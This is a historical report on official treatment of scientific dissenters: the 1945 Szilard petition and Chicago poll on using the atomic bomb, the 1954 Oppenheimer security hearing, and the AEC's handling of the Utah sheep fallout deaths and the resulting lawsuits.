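Some writers say that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest thinks he only dissuaded Teller. Teller may not have needed much persuading. In his reply to Szilard that July, he wrote that using the bomb in combat might even be for the best, since it could help convince people that another war would be fatal. The historian Martin Sherwin has also found evidence that Oppenheimer and Teller never disagreed on the matter.

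Oppenheimer was not applying his rule evenly, since as a member of the Scientific Panel he had just advised the government on how to use the bomb. He could have answered that Stimson had asked for his opinion and not anyone else's. Even so, his advice to Teller kept the petition from the scientists who knew the weapon best. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about the petition and thought it a good idea, but she believed the military had long since decided to use the bomb whatever anyone said.

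### The Chicago poll

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the scientists there thought. Daniels delivered the questions in person to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. Each person chose one option and put its number in an envelope, and Daniels had every copy of the questions destroyed. Daniels (1945), *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, dates the vote to Thursday, July 18, but that day was a Wednesday. The more likely date is Thursday, July 12, four days before the bomb test.

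About 250 people could have voted, and 150 did.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
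| 4. Make a public demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District from Oak Ridge, added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent of the scientists favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest called this inaccurate and instead added the second and third rows, which gives 72 percent for a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender. The first three rows can also be read as showing that 87 percent accepted military use at some stage.

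These sums are all correct, but the second option is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean exploding a bomb over a remote army base, or it could mean destroying part of a city and then pausing. Daniels did not define it, and nearly half the voters chose it. The safest conclusion is that 127 of the 150 voters, or 85 percent, did not choose immediate use on purely military grounds. That option was close to what the Interim Committee had already recommended. The poll did not include Szilard's own proposal, which was to publish the surrender terms first.

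### How the petition traveled

Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels. According to Gest, he gave it to Compton on July 19 in a sealed envelope, with a request that only the person authorized to open the president's mail open it. Compton passed it to Nichols. On July 25 Nichols sent it to Groves with the other petitions, the poll result and a covering letter.

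Nichols recommended forwarding everything to the president with "the proper comments". He thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas in proper channels, and that the papers taken together supported the existing plans. But Groves kept them for a week. His office delivered them to Stimson's on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Stimson was at the War Department on August 1, not still in Europe as the museum's account says. Ptak (2008) reproduces his diary entry for that day, which describes a meeting there with Groves and Stimson's assistant George Harrison about the official history of the project that the government planned to publish after the bombing. Harrison put the petition in the secret file. When Gest examined the envelope decades later, he found that someone had torn it open roughly and that it had no mark of official receipt.

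Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the reasons for not forwarding the papers in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to give their views through the Scientific Panel. He concluded that forwarding the papers would therefore serve no useful purpose, "particularly since the President was not then in the country".

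The excuse about Truman's absence is weak. Groves sent his report on the bomb test to Potsdam by courier. Stimson received it three days after its date and promptly took it to Truman. At the same speed, the petition could have reached Truman before July 25, when the military finalized the order to bomb Japan. Arneson also described the petition as urging the United States not to use the bomb in the war at all, which was close to the demand Szilard had made on July 3 but had since abandoned.

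### Groves and Szilard

On July 4, 1945, Groves attended a Pentagon meeting at which the British government formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The same day he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in May 1943. He told Cherwell that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security". Gene Dannen's notes to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* explain that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had given Cherwell secret information.

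Cherwell's reply was no help to him. Szilard had complained about excessive compartmentalization and worried about an arms race, but his security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". When Cherwell asked about work that had grown out of research at Oxford, Szilard refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government.

Groves did not mention the petition in his letter, and he had distrusted Szilard long before the petition existed. He said he was gathering facts to prevent any unjustified action. The timing is still suspicious, because Szilard had finished the first version of the petition only the day before the letter. But it does not show that Groves knew about the petition.

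The Army put more direct pressure on Szilard after the war. In August 1945 he told its Chicago office that he would stop treating the petition as classified unless someone told him in writing that it contained a military secret. He then offered the text to the journal *Science*, but within days had to wire the editors that he could not release it. Groves wanted it marked Secret again. The officer who wrote to Szilard guessed that Groves was worried readers would conclude there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed the work.

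According to the letters in Szilard's file, the Army also told him that publication would violate his employment contract with the University of Chicago. He protested to the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, writing that the Army's definition of "Secret" covered information that might injure the prestige of any government activity. The modern ban on classifying information to spare an agency embarrassment did not yet exist.

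Szilard escaped serious punishment, but it is less clear what happened to the other signers. Two undated lists in the archive, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Dannen, who published the signers' job titles, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists to retaliate. The museum reports that few of the signers kept working in the weapons industry, because many could not get a security clearance and others objected to the work on moral grounds.

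This is suggestive but not proof. Most of the signers had come to Chicago temporarily from other universities and laboratories, so many would have left anyway. Applying Martin's double standard test would require the records of similar colleagues who had not signed.

### When the public could read the texts

Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify the Franck Report in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he edited, published it that May. Officials first required eight changes. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares these with the original. Some concerned technical matters, such as the use of thorium, and others were purely political. The censors removed the statement that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an international agreement, and they altered a remark about "military tacticians". They blacked out one sentence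 so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he found another copy in 2014. It appears to express a fear that other nations would see America as "a nascent Germany".

The *Bulletin* published the Chicago poll in February 1948, but the government did not declassify the petition until 1958, thirteen years after Szilard first tried to publish it. Yet in June 1946 the pacifist A. J. Muste, who was pressing for the petition's release, had understood from an Army general that the War Department would leave publication to the signers.

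### Overruled or suppressed?

The four questions set out at the start of this report have different answers for the two documents.

| | Franck Report | Szilard petition |
|---|---|---|
| Did it reach the person deciding? | It reached Stimson's office, and the Interim Committee considered the idea of a demonstration. Probably not Truman | It reached Stimson's office but not Truman |
| In time? | Yes, though after the committee's first recommendation | Scientists handed it over in time, but it reached Washington after the bombing order |
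| Answered on its merits? | Partly, by Compton and the Scientific Panel | No |
| What happened to the dissenters? | No known penalty for the report itself | Groves sought evidence against Szilard. The effect on other signers is uncertain |

A defender of the government can say that it heard the scientists and disagreed with them. Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk (2011) that Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found the report's recommendations unpersuasive. The four members of the panel understood the weapon as well as anyone, and they considered a demonstration. The government also had few bombs to spare. Besides a single uranium bomb, it expected one plutonium bomb, the type it had tested, in early August and another about August 24. In his 1991 memoirs, Truman's adviser Clark Clifford recalled Truman telling him that he had considered a demonstration and decided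 it would not suffice after so terrible a war.

The opposing case rests on how the objections were passed up the chain. The Chicago scientists learned of the committee's recommendation only after its members had agreed on it. Compton, who was supposed to carry their views to Washington, criticized them in a covering note and then helped write the panel's reply. Compartmentalization limited who could sign the petition, and officers stopped it at Oak Ridge. Clifford himself wrote that Truman never received a full-scale argument for a demonstration.

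The Franck Report is better described as overruled than suppressed, although the government gave it a hurried and incomplete hearing. The lie about Stimson's absence obstructed the report, but the committee still heard the idea of a demonstration. Officials did suppress the Szilard petition, even if they sincerely believed that the president had already made up his mind. It was addressed to him, and they had no authority to decide the matter for him, but they held it until it was useless and then filed it.

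### What Truman might have done

Most historians doubt that reading the petition would have changed Truman's decision. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and that the petition could not have halted the project's momentum. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as a decision not to override existing plans. Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz believe that he made a real choice between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare, which makes it more plausible that an argument could have influenced him. Gest regretted that the petition never reached Truman, but had not expected it to influence more than the choice of targets.

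Truman could also have replied that he was already meeting Szilard's main condition. On July 26 the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms and called on Japan to surrender. Japan did not accept. Szilard might have objected that the terms were not detailed enough, but his petition did not require the United States to mention the atomic bomb.

The best reason to think the scientists' objections might have mattered comes from Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, which argues that Truman sincerely misunderstood what was about to happen. Truman wrote in his journal on July 25 that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. On August 10, after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop and that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

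If Wellerstein is right, a plain statement that the bomb would destroy a city full of civilians could have made Truman ask about the target while there was still time to change it. Szilard included such a statement in his first version of the petition, but in the version he sent, he wrote only of "attacks on Japan" and mentioned the annihilation of cities as a future danger.

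## Losing access: the Oppenheimer security hearing

Oppenheimer helped advise the government on using the bomb in 1945, and after the war he became its leading scientific adviser on nuclear weapons. He chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and served on dozens of other panels. In 1954 the AEC revoked his security clearance.

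A clearance matters more to an adviser on secret weapons than a salary or a title. Officials can dismiss anyone who loses it as out of date, without having to show that the advice was wrong. Oppenheimer had made nearly the same point in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in July 1953. Lawrence and Groves had publicly doubted the official view of Soviet atomic progress, and Oppenheimer wrote that their advice was "unavailing" and their public counsel "wrong" because neither man still worked for an agency with access to the evidence.

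The AEC's decision also ended Oppenheimer's work for other agencies. Eugene Zuckert (1954), one of the commissioners who voted against him, explained in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that the AEC itself had hardly consulted Oppenheimer since 1952. But other agencies relied on its clearance when they sought his advice, and Los Alamos still sent him detailed reports on its weapons.

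### The advice against a crash program

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". Such a weapon would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden.

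The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that only a full test, not calculation or laboratory experiments, could settle whether a hydrogen bomb design would work, and that the designers might need many tests. It still gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, designers could make the bomb as powerful as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected a bomb that an aircraft could carry to explode with hundreds of times the force of existing bombs and to damage hundreds of square miles.

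All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. They argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter vast numbers of civilians, that existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, and that American restraint could set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that other nations join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

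The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it asked the AEC to study building more plants for bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

On January 31, 1950, Truman directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, then an AEC commissioner, had lobbied hard against the committee's advice, as had Teller and Lawrence, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case. Truman had overruled the committee, but Oppenheimer still had his chairmanship and his clearance. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam then found a workable design, and Wellerstein (2022) notes in *Oppenheimer* that by 1951 Oppenheimer favored building the weapon.

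### From disagreement to accusation

Oppenheimer continued to make enemies. In 1951 he contributed to a study that recommended defending Western Europe with many small fission weapons instead of relying on large hydrogen bombs. The next summer he played a minor part in one that called for more effort on air defense. Both studies upset Air Force officials, who had built their budgets around long-range bombers. Strauss also had a personal grievance. *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* (Jaeggli, 2022) recounts how, at a congressional hearing in 1949, Oppenheimer mocked Strauss's fears about exporting radioactive isotopes by rating the isotopes less important than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. When President Dwight Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the AEC in June 1953, Strauss told him he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with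 the program.

On November 7, 1953, William Borden, a former staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that, in his opinion, Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*). He began with Oppenheimer's Communist ties before 1942, then treated Oppenheimer's later policy advice as further evidence. He wrote that Oppenheimer had worked tirelessly to delay the hydrogen bomb and had opposed every postwar effort to produce more bomb material. The second claim was false, since Oppenheimer's committee had asked the AEC in 1949 to look into producing more of it.

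The FBI judged that Borden had distorted many of his charges, but it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official called the allegations "a rehash of old stuff". Eisenhower had seen no proof of disloyalty, but on December 3 he ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. His aides feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing officials of protecting Communists, would learn of the charges and use them against the administration.

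Strauss hoped that Oppenheimer would resign quietly. On December 21 he met with Oppenheimer, joined by Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded the Szilard petition to Groves in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager. They showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. Oppenheimer replied that resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve the government.

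*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953), a letter dated December 23, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends, relatives and causes between 1938 and 1943. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman decided to pursue it, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. Nichols wrote that the allegations raised doubts about Oppenheimer's loyalty "until disproved", which put the burden of proof on Oppenheimer.

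Zuckert later defended including the hydrogen bomb charge, arguing that someone had alleged Oppenheimer gave his advice from improper motives and that an inquiry could hardly test the allegation without examining the advice. This is a reasonable argument for investigating his motives, but it does not justify counting the advice against him once the inquiry had found no disloyal motive.

### The hearing

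A three-man board heard the case in Washington from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army, chaired the board. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a former head of the Sperry Corporation, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor. Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer whom Strauss had recruited from outside the AEC, presented the case against Oppenheimer.

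Strauss did much to prejudice the outcome. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he chose the board's members largely because he thought they would rule against Oppenheimer. At his request, the FBI bugged the office where Oppenheimer first discussed the charges with his lawyers, and it kept listening to their conversations. McMillan's *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* counts at least 273 wiretap reports that an FBI official delivered to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss used them to advise Robb on how to question witnesses. Before the hearing opened, the board spent a week studying the government's files with Robb, without the defense present. Strauss also kept his vote on the final decision.

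Oppenheimer's chief lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had asked in advance for documents such as the records of Oppenheimer's 1947 clearance, but Nichols refused. During the hearing the AEC declassified some of the papers it had withheld, sometimes just as Robb began questioning a witness about them. Garrison complained that this could make people look dishonest when they had merely forgotten something from a decade earlier.

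Nichols answered that Garrison had declined to seek a clearance in February and had changed his mind only on March 26, too late for the background check. Robb's clearance took eight days. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) maintained that Oppenheimer had received "a just hearing", noting that he had four lawyers and three extensions of time and could cross-examine every witness. But the other side had been listening to the defense prepare, which made the right to cross-examine worth much less. The other commissioners seem not to have known what Strauss was doing.

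Both sides also released papers from the confidential proceedings. Garrison gave the charges and Oppenheimer's reply to *The New York Times* because he expected McCarthy to reveal the case at any moment. In June, the AEC published the 992-page transcript, although Gray had told witnesses more than thirty times that the AEC would not initiate any release. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who drafted the charges and later resigned, said Strauss had learned from a bug that the defense feared publication would ruin Oppenheimer's image.

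### Teller and the other witnesses

Most of the forty witnesses supported Oppenheimer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), of the 38 besides Oppenheimer and his wife, 30 did not consider him a security risk, five did, and three were not asked directly. Conant argued that if Communist sympathies had led Oppenheimer to oppose the hydrogen bomb, they would have influenced his other advice too, yet much of that advice had harmed Soviet interests. Groves said he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever knowingly committed a disloyal act, but added that he would not clear him under the law at the time, as he read it.

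Teller's testimony became the best known. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he had always assumed that Oppenheimer was loyal but had often found Oppenheimer's actions confused and hard to understand. He wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Gray then asked whether clearing Oppenheimer would endanger the country. Teller saw no reason to deny clearance if the question was one of intent, but he thought it wiser not to grant it if the question was one of "wisdom and judgment, as demonstrated by actions since 1945". By the second standard, an adviser could lose his clearance for giving bad advice in good faith.

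Many physicists regarded Teller's testimony as a betrayal and shunned him. Jaeggli writes that his testimony and Groves's carried more weight than all the rest combined. Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on “Loyalty” (1948)*, doubts that Teller changed anyone's mind and points out that his testimony filled only 18 pages of the transcript. Oppenheimer's filled about 230, and in Wellerstein's view Oppenheimer was the most damaging witness. The Commission's final opinion supports Wellerstein, because none of its six examples of Oppenheimer's dishonesty depends on Teller.

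### The false story about Chevalier

Robb's best material came from Oppenheimer's conduct in 1943. The previous winter his friend Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French, had told him that an engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer refused but did not report the approach for about eight months. In August 1943 he told Boris Pash, an Army security officer, that an intermediary had made three approaches, but he withheld Chevalier's name and did not reveal that he himself was the person approached. He named Chevalier only in December, after Groves ordered him to.

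When the FBI interviewed him in 1946, Oppenheimer said there had been only one approach and that he had made up the rest. At the hearing he accepted Robb's description of the 1943 story as a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". Asked why he had told it, he said he had been an idiot. Nichols thought the 1943 story was more likely to be true, since a man trying to protect an innocent friend would hardly invent a story that made the friend look worse. The Commission did not choose between the versions, reasoning that Oppenheimer had committed a crime if he lied in 1943 and perjury if he lied at the hearing.

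Wellerstein thinks that Oppenheimer was probably protecting his brother Frank, a physicist and former Communist. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* cite FBI papers on a story that Frank had been involved. An Army security officer passed the story to the bureau in December 1943. Protecting Frank would explain the lie but not excuse it, because Oppenheimer was running the most secret laboratory in the country and had misled officers who were investigating a real attempt at espionage. He also admitted that while he was in charge of Los Alamos he had an affair with a former fiancée who had belonged to the Communist Party. In December 1953 he saw Chevalier again in Paris.

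### The changing reasons

The board ruled against Oppenheimer 2 to 1 on May 27, and the Commission did so 4 to 1 on June 29, the day before his consultant's contract was due to expire. The officials who opposed him gave different reasons.

| Who decided | Result | Main reasons | Use of the hydrogen bomb dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, the board majority | Against clearance | Disregard for security rules, susceptibility to influence, lack of candor | His conduct was disturbing enough to count against him |
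| Nichols, in his advice to the Commission | Against | Communist ties, the Chevalier story, untruthfulness, obstruction | Only as evidence of untruthfulness |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell | Against | "Fundamental defects" of character, and associations | They denied that his opinions mattered |
| Murray | Against | Disobedience to security rules, which he equated with disloyalty | He rejected it as a ground |
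| Evans, on the board | For | No evidence that Oppenheimer was disloyal or had obstructed the program | It gave no ground for denial |
| Smyth, on the Commission | For | Oppenheimer had never revealed a secret | The evidence did not support the charge |

The board's majority did not doubt Oppenheimer's loyalty and credited him with an unusual ability to keep secrets. It also found that he had not openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision or refused to cooperate. Yet it held that work on the bomb would have gone faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it. According to TIME's *THE ATOM*, Gray and Morgan were also concerned that he had used his influence on questions that were not purely technical, and that his views did not necessarily serve the country's "strongest offensive military interests". They wrote that nobody should be tried for his opinions, but because they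 had found no obstruction, they had little to object to except his attitude.

Evans replied that Oppenheimer had not hindered the hydrogen bomb. He called the failure to clear Oppenheimer "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country", according to a June 1954 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

After scientists protested the board's remarks on enthusiasm, Nichols focused on Oppenheimer's truthfulness. Garrison could not answer this new version of the case because he first saw Nichols's recommendation when the AEC published it after the decision. The Commission's majority also said that neither it nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This was misleading about the board, which had listed his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program among the four reasons for its ruling.

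The majority did use one episode from the debate. Two weeks before the committee met in October 1949, Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the country building the weapon but could not conclude that it should not. Oppenheimer left this out of the committee's report, and at the hearing he at first denied knowing what Seaborg had thought. If he withheld the letter deliberately, he suppressed a colleague's dissent. Henry Smyth (1954), in the same *Decision and Opinions*, thought deliberate withholding unlikely because Oppenheimer had left the letter in the files he handed over to the AEC. Seaborg had also called his views tentative, and he did not object when the committee reviewed its advice in December.

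Smyth, a physicist and the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, called the Chevalier lie "inexcusable", but the lie was eleven years old and he found the remaining evidence thin. Smyth wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship", and he thought the Commission had only to decide whether Oppenheimer was likely to reveal secrets. Eleven years of surveillance had produced no sign that Oppenheimer ever had.

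Thomas Murray (1954), also in *Decision and Opinions*, agreed that the government must not punish dissent and warned against creating a "crime of opinion". He still called Oppenheimer disloyal, because he defined loyalty for people in secret work as exact obedience to security rules. Neither the board nor any other commissioner called Oppenheimer disloyal.

### Security decision or retaliation?

Oppenheimer had broken rules that the AEC was entitled to enforce, so officials could say they withdrew his clearance for his conduct rather than his advice. They could also cite an order Eisenhower signed in April 1953, which required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent" with national security. That was arguably a stricter test than the one Oppenheimer had passed in 1947.

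Oppenheimer's earlier clearances are still hard to explain away. Groves knew about Chevalier in 1943 and kept Oppenheimer on. The AEC's commissioners reviewed his file in 1947 and cleared him unanimously. Walter Whitman, who had chaired a Defense Department research board, also reviewed the file before recommending Oppenheimer's reappointment as a consultant in 1953. He testified that, as far as he could remember, it had contained everything in Nichols's letter except the hydrogen bomb charge. Comparing Oppenheimer's later treatment with these clearances is a version of Martin's double standard test, and it shows that much the same record had been acceptable until he had powerful opponents.

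Garrison also proposed a milder option, in which the AEC would restore Oppenheimer's clearance but not use his services before his contract ran out in June. Strauss and Nichols refused. Zuckert argued that Garrison's plan would only have postponed the question, because other agencies would have kept seeking Oppenheimer's advice. He may have been right, but his argument also shows that denying clearance served to remove Oppenheimer as an adviser throughout the government.

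The case is best explained as partly retaliation and partly a response to real misconduct. Wellerstein calls its motivation "entirely a sham" but finds it very hard to argue that Oppenheimer met the security standards of 1954.

### The 2022 order

The AEC gave Oppenheimer its Enrico Fermi Award in 1963 but never reversed its decision. The Energy Department released the full hearing transcript in 2014, and scholars found nothing damning in the previously secret parts, according to East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. On December 16, 2022, more than half a century after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. Granholm (2022) said in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* that the AEC had violated its own regulations and that evidence of bias and unfairness had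 continued to emerge. In her order, she found these failures serious enough to affect the fairness of the proceeding but did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

Wellerstein therefore describes the decision as vacated but not vindicated. He believes the AEC would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its own rules. He adds that a ruling in Oppenheimer's favor on the merits might have implied that lying to security officers is acceptable, a precedent no department that grants clearances would want to set.

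### Did other scientists fall silent?

The Council of the American Physical Society warned in June 1954 that advisers who feared later punishment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Fred Ribe, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, organized a petition arguing that the board's reasoning would make it harder to recruit scientists for defense laboratories. He collected 282 signatures within a day and nearly 500 in all, from more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff. Strauss wrote back that the AEC did not want "yes men". When he visited the laboratory, scientists told him that the hearing had created a "very grave morale problem".

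The petition is good evidence that people were angry, but it does little to show that they were silenced, because hundreds who needed clearances for their own jobs signed a public protest. Ribe later led a division at Los Alamos. A chilling effect would be more likely among people who had no such group to join. Wellerstein's colleague Ed Friedman, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to organize a protest in support of Oppenheimer, and his professors told him to keep his head down if he wanted to avoid political trouble. This is a direct example, but it is one person's recollection and concerns a student's politics rather than a scientist's technical advice.

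Some of the fear predated the hearing. In 1948 Teller hesitated to return to Los Alamos because he worried that investigators might judge his loyalty by his reading and his friends. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, reassured him but suggested that Teller might give the FBI the names of two friends whose politics he had mentioned. The protests in the summer of 1954 are not enough to show that the Oppenheimer case made advisers more cautious, which would require comparing what advisers recommended before and after that year.

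The government's loss of Oppenheimer's own advice is easier to document. Shortly before the Commission voted, Lee DuBridge, who chaired a White House science advisory committee, told the commissioners that his committee was about to begin a major study of national security. He wrote that Oppenheimer's knowledge and counsel would be "of critical importance" to the study.

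## Pushing critics to the margins: the Atomic Energy Commission and fallout

The AEC shut Oppenheimer out of secret work by revoking his clearance. This tactic was less useful against scientists who worried about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and the wind carries elsewhere. Much of what they wanted to discuss was not secret, and some of them needed no clearance. But many relied on the AEC for money, staff, data or a place on a conference program, and officials could withdraw these without forbidding anyone to speak.

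The AEC had a conflict of interest in judging its critics. It tested bombs in Nevada, paid for much of the research on whether the tests harmed anyone, and assured people living downwind of their safety. If its biologists found greater danger, its weapons designers would have a harder time continuing the tests. Outsiders could seldom check its findings. Federal judge Christensen wrote in *Bulloch v. United States* (1982) that the AEC and its associates had enjoyed "a virtual monopoly of knowledge".

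John Gofman, a physician and chemist, described this conflict of interest in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995). In 1962 the AEC wanted him to set up a biomedical division at Livermore, its weapons laboratory in California. He asked why, since the AEC already had 18 or 19 laboratories. Livermore's director, John Foster, told him that the commissioners were under attack over radioactive iodine in Utah's milk and hoped biomedical advice would spare them another scandal. Gofman replied that biologists could not stop fallout from coming down.

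### Why AEC scientists defended the tests

President Truman established the Nevada Test Site in December 1950, the year after the first Soviet atomic test, while American troops were fighting in Korea. The test range in the Pacific was far from the weapons laboratories, and officials feared the war might threaten it. Scientists who believed that better weapons would deter a Soviet attack could reasonably accept some risk from fallout, but nobody had asked the ranchers of Nevada and Utah whether they accepted it.

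They also had grounds for thinking the risk small. According to Gofman, many of the AEC's medical leaders came from radiology, where doctors had given thousands of infants 200 to 400 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) to shrink the thymus gland, which they wrongly blamed for sudden deaths. The doctors saw no harm within a year and assumed there would be none, but cancers can take decades to appear. Researchers studying the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found extra leukemia by the 1950s but did not report extra breast cancer until after 1965. Gofman himself said in a 1957 speech that nobody had proved any harm from testing. He later called this position senseless because it left the public to prove the danger.

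### The Utah sheep

In the spring of 1953 the AEC exploded eleven devices in Nevada. Two of them, "Nancy" on March 24 and "Harry" on May 19, dropped fallout where 11,710 sheep from Utah were grazing. That spring and summer 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died.

Four veterinarians were among the first investigators. Robert Veenstra, an Army officer, wrote in June that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". Robert Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital under an AEC contract, agreed. Monroe Holmes and Arthur Wolff of the Public Health Service thought fallout had caused, or might have caused, the deaths. By the time the four arrived, the ranchers had destroyed the carcasses, leaving only survivors to examine.

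The AEC commissioned further studies and called a meeting at Los Alamos on October 27. According to Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015), an AEC official then wrote in a short report that most of the evidence was against fallout as the cause of the sheep deaths. Those present signed it, although Veenstra, Holmes and Thompsett still disagreed. In January 1954 the AEC announced it was "evident" that radioactivity had not killed the sheep, and named the federal agencies that agreed.

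The ranchers sued in February 1955. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped the government prepare its defense, wrote to Veenstra that he "shouldn't like to go into this thing divided within our own Corps". He then visited Veenstra and argued with him for three hours. On April 7 Veenstra wrote a letter defending his opinion but marked it unsent, and the same day he wrote another giving the opinion up. In May Trum sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing Thompsett's view, which Thompsett signed with minor changes. When the ranchers' lawyers asked whether any investigator had disagreed with the AEC's report, the government answered that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees".

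Judge Christensen heard the case in 1956. He faulted the AEC for giving no warning and for not finding out where the sheep were, but ruled that the ranchers had not proved that fallout killed the animals. Veenstra testified for the ranchers, but the judge remembered the testimony as not very impressive.

After congressional hearings in 1979 brought out new documents, the ranchers returned to the same judge, who ruled in 1982 that the government had committed fraud on his court. Besides the pressure on the veterinarians, he relied on experiments the AEC had paid for at Hanford, Washington, where Leo Bustad had fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. Bustad reported the results to the AEC in 1952. Four of the nine lambs in one group were stillborn, and the other five weighed about half as much as normal lambs. Holmes had described very similar lambs in Utah, but the comparison of the two flocks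 that the government gave the court mentioned Bustad's lamb report only in its references.

Judge Christensen also found that the AEC had claimed to know more about the dose than it did. Its witnesses told him that the sheep could not have received more than 5 roentgens, an older unit roughly equal to the rad here. A 1953 staff report gave the same limit but contained figures that implied 30 to 100. Still, Christensen found no broad conspiracy and no motive of personal gain. He thought officials had wanted only to protect the testing program.

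A federal appeals court reversed him in 1985, with two of its seven judges dissenting. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the ranchers already had all the information they needed at the first trial, including the veterinarians' original reports and references to the Hanford studies. The accused witnesses had all denied suppressing evidence or feeling any pressure. Seth also thought the science favored the government, because the Hanford ewes had developed damaged thyroid glands and the Utah ewes had not, and because cold weather, poor food and disease could explain the deaths. He wrote that nobody had offered evidence of harm to the horses with the sheep, though Thompsett had described what he thought were radiation burns on one family's horses.

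Judge McKay, dissenting, argued that the proper question was whether the government had tried to make the lamb report harder to find, not whether more diligent lawyers could have found it. He thought the judge who had watched the witnesses was the best person to decide that. The ranchers never got a new trial. Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990) reported that a House committee had removed payments for sheep from that year's bill to compensate fallout victims.

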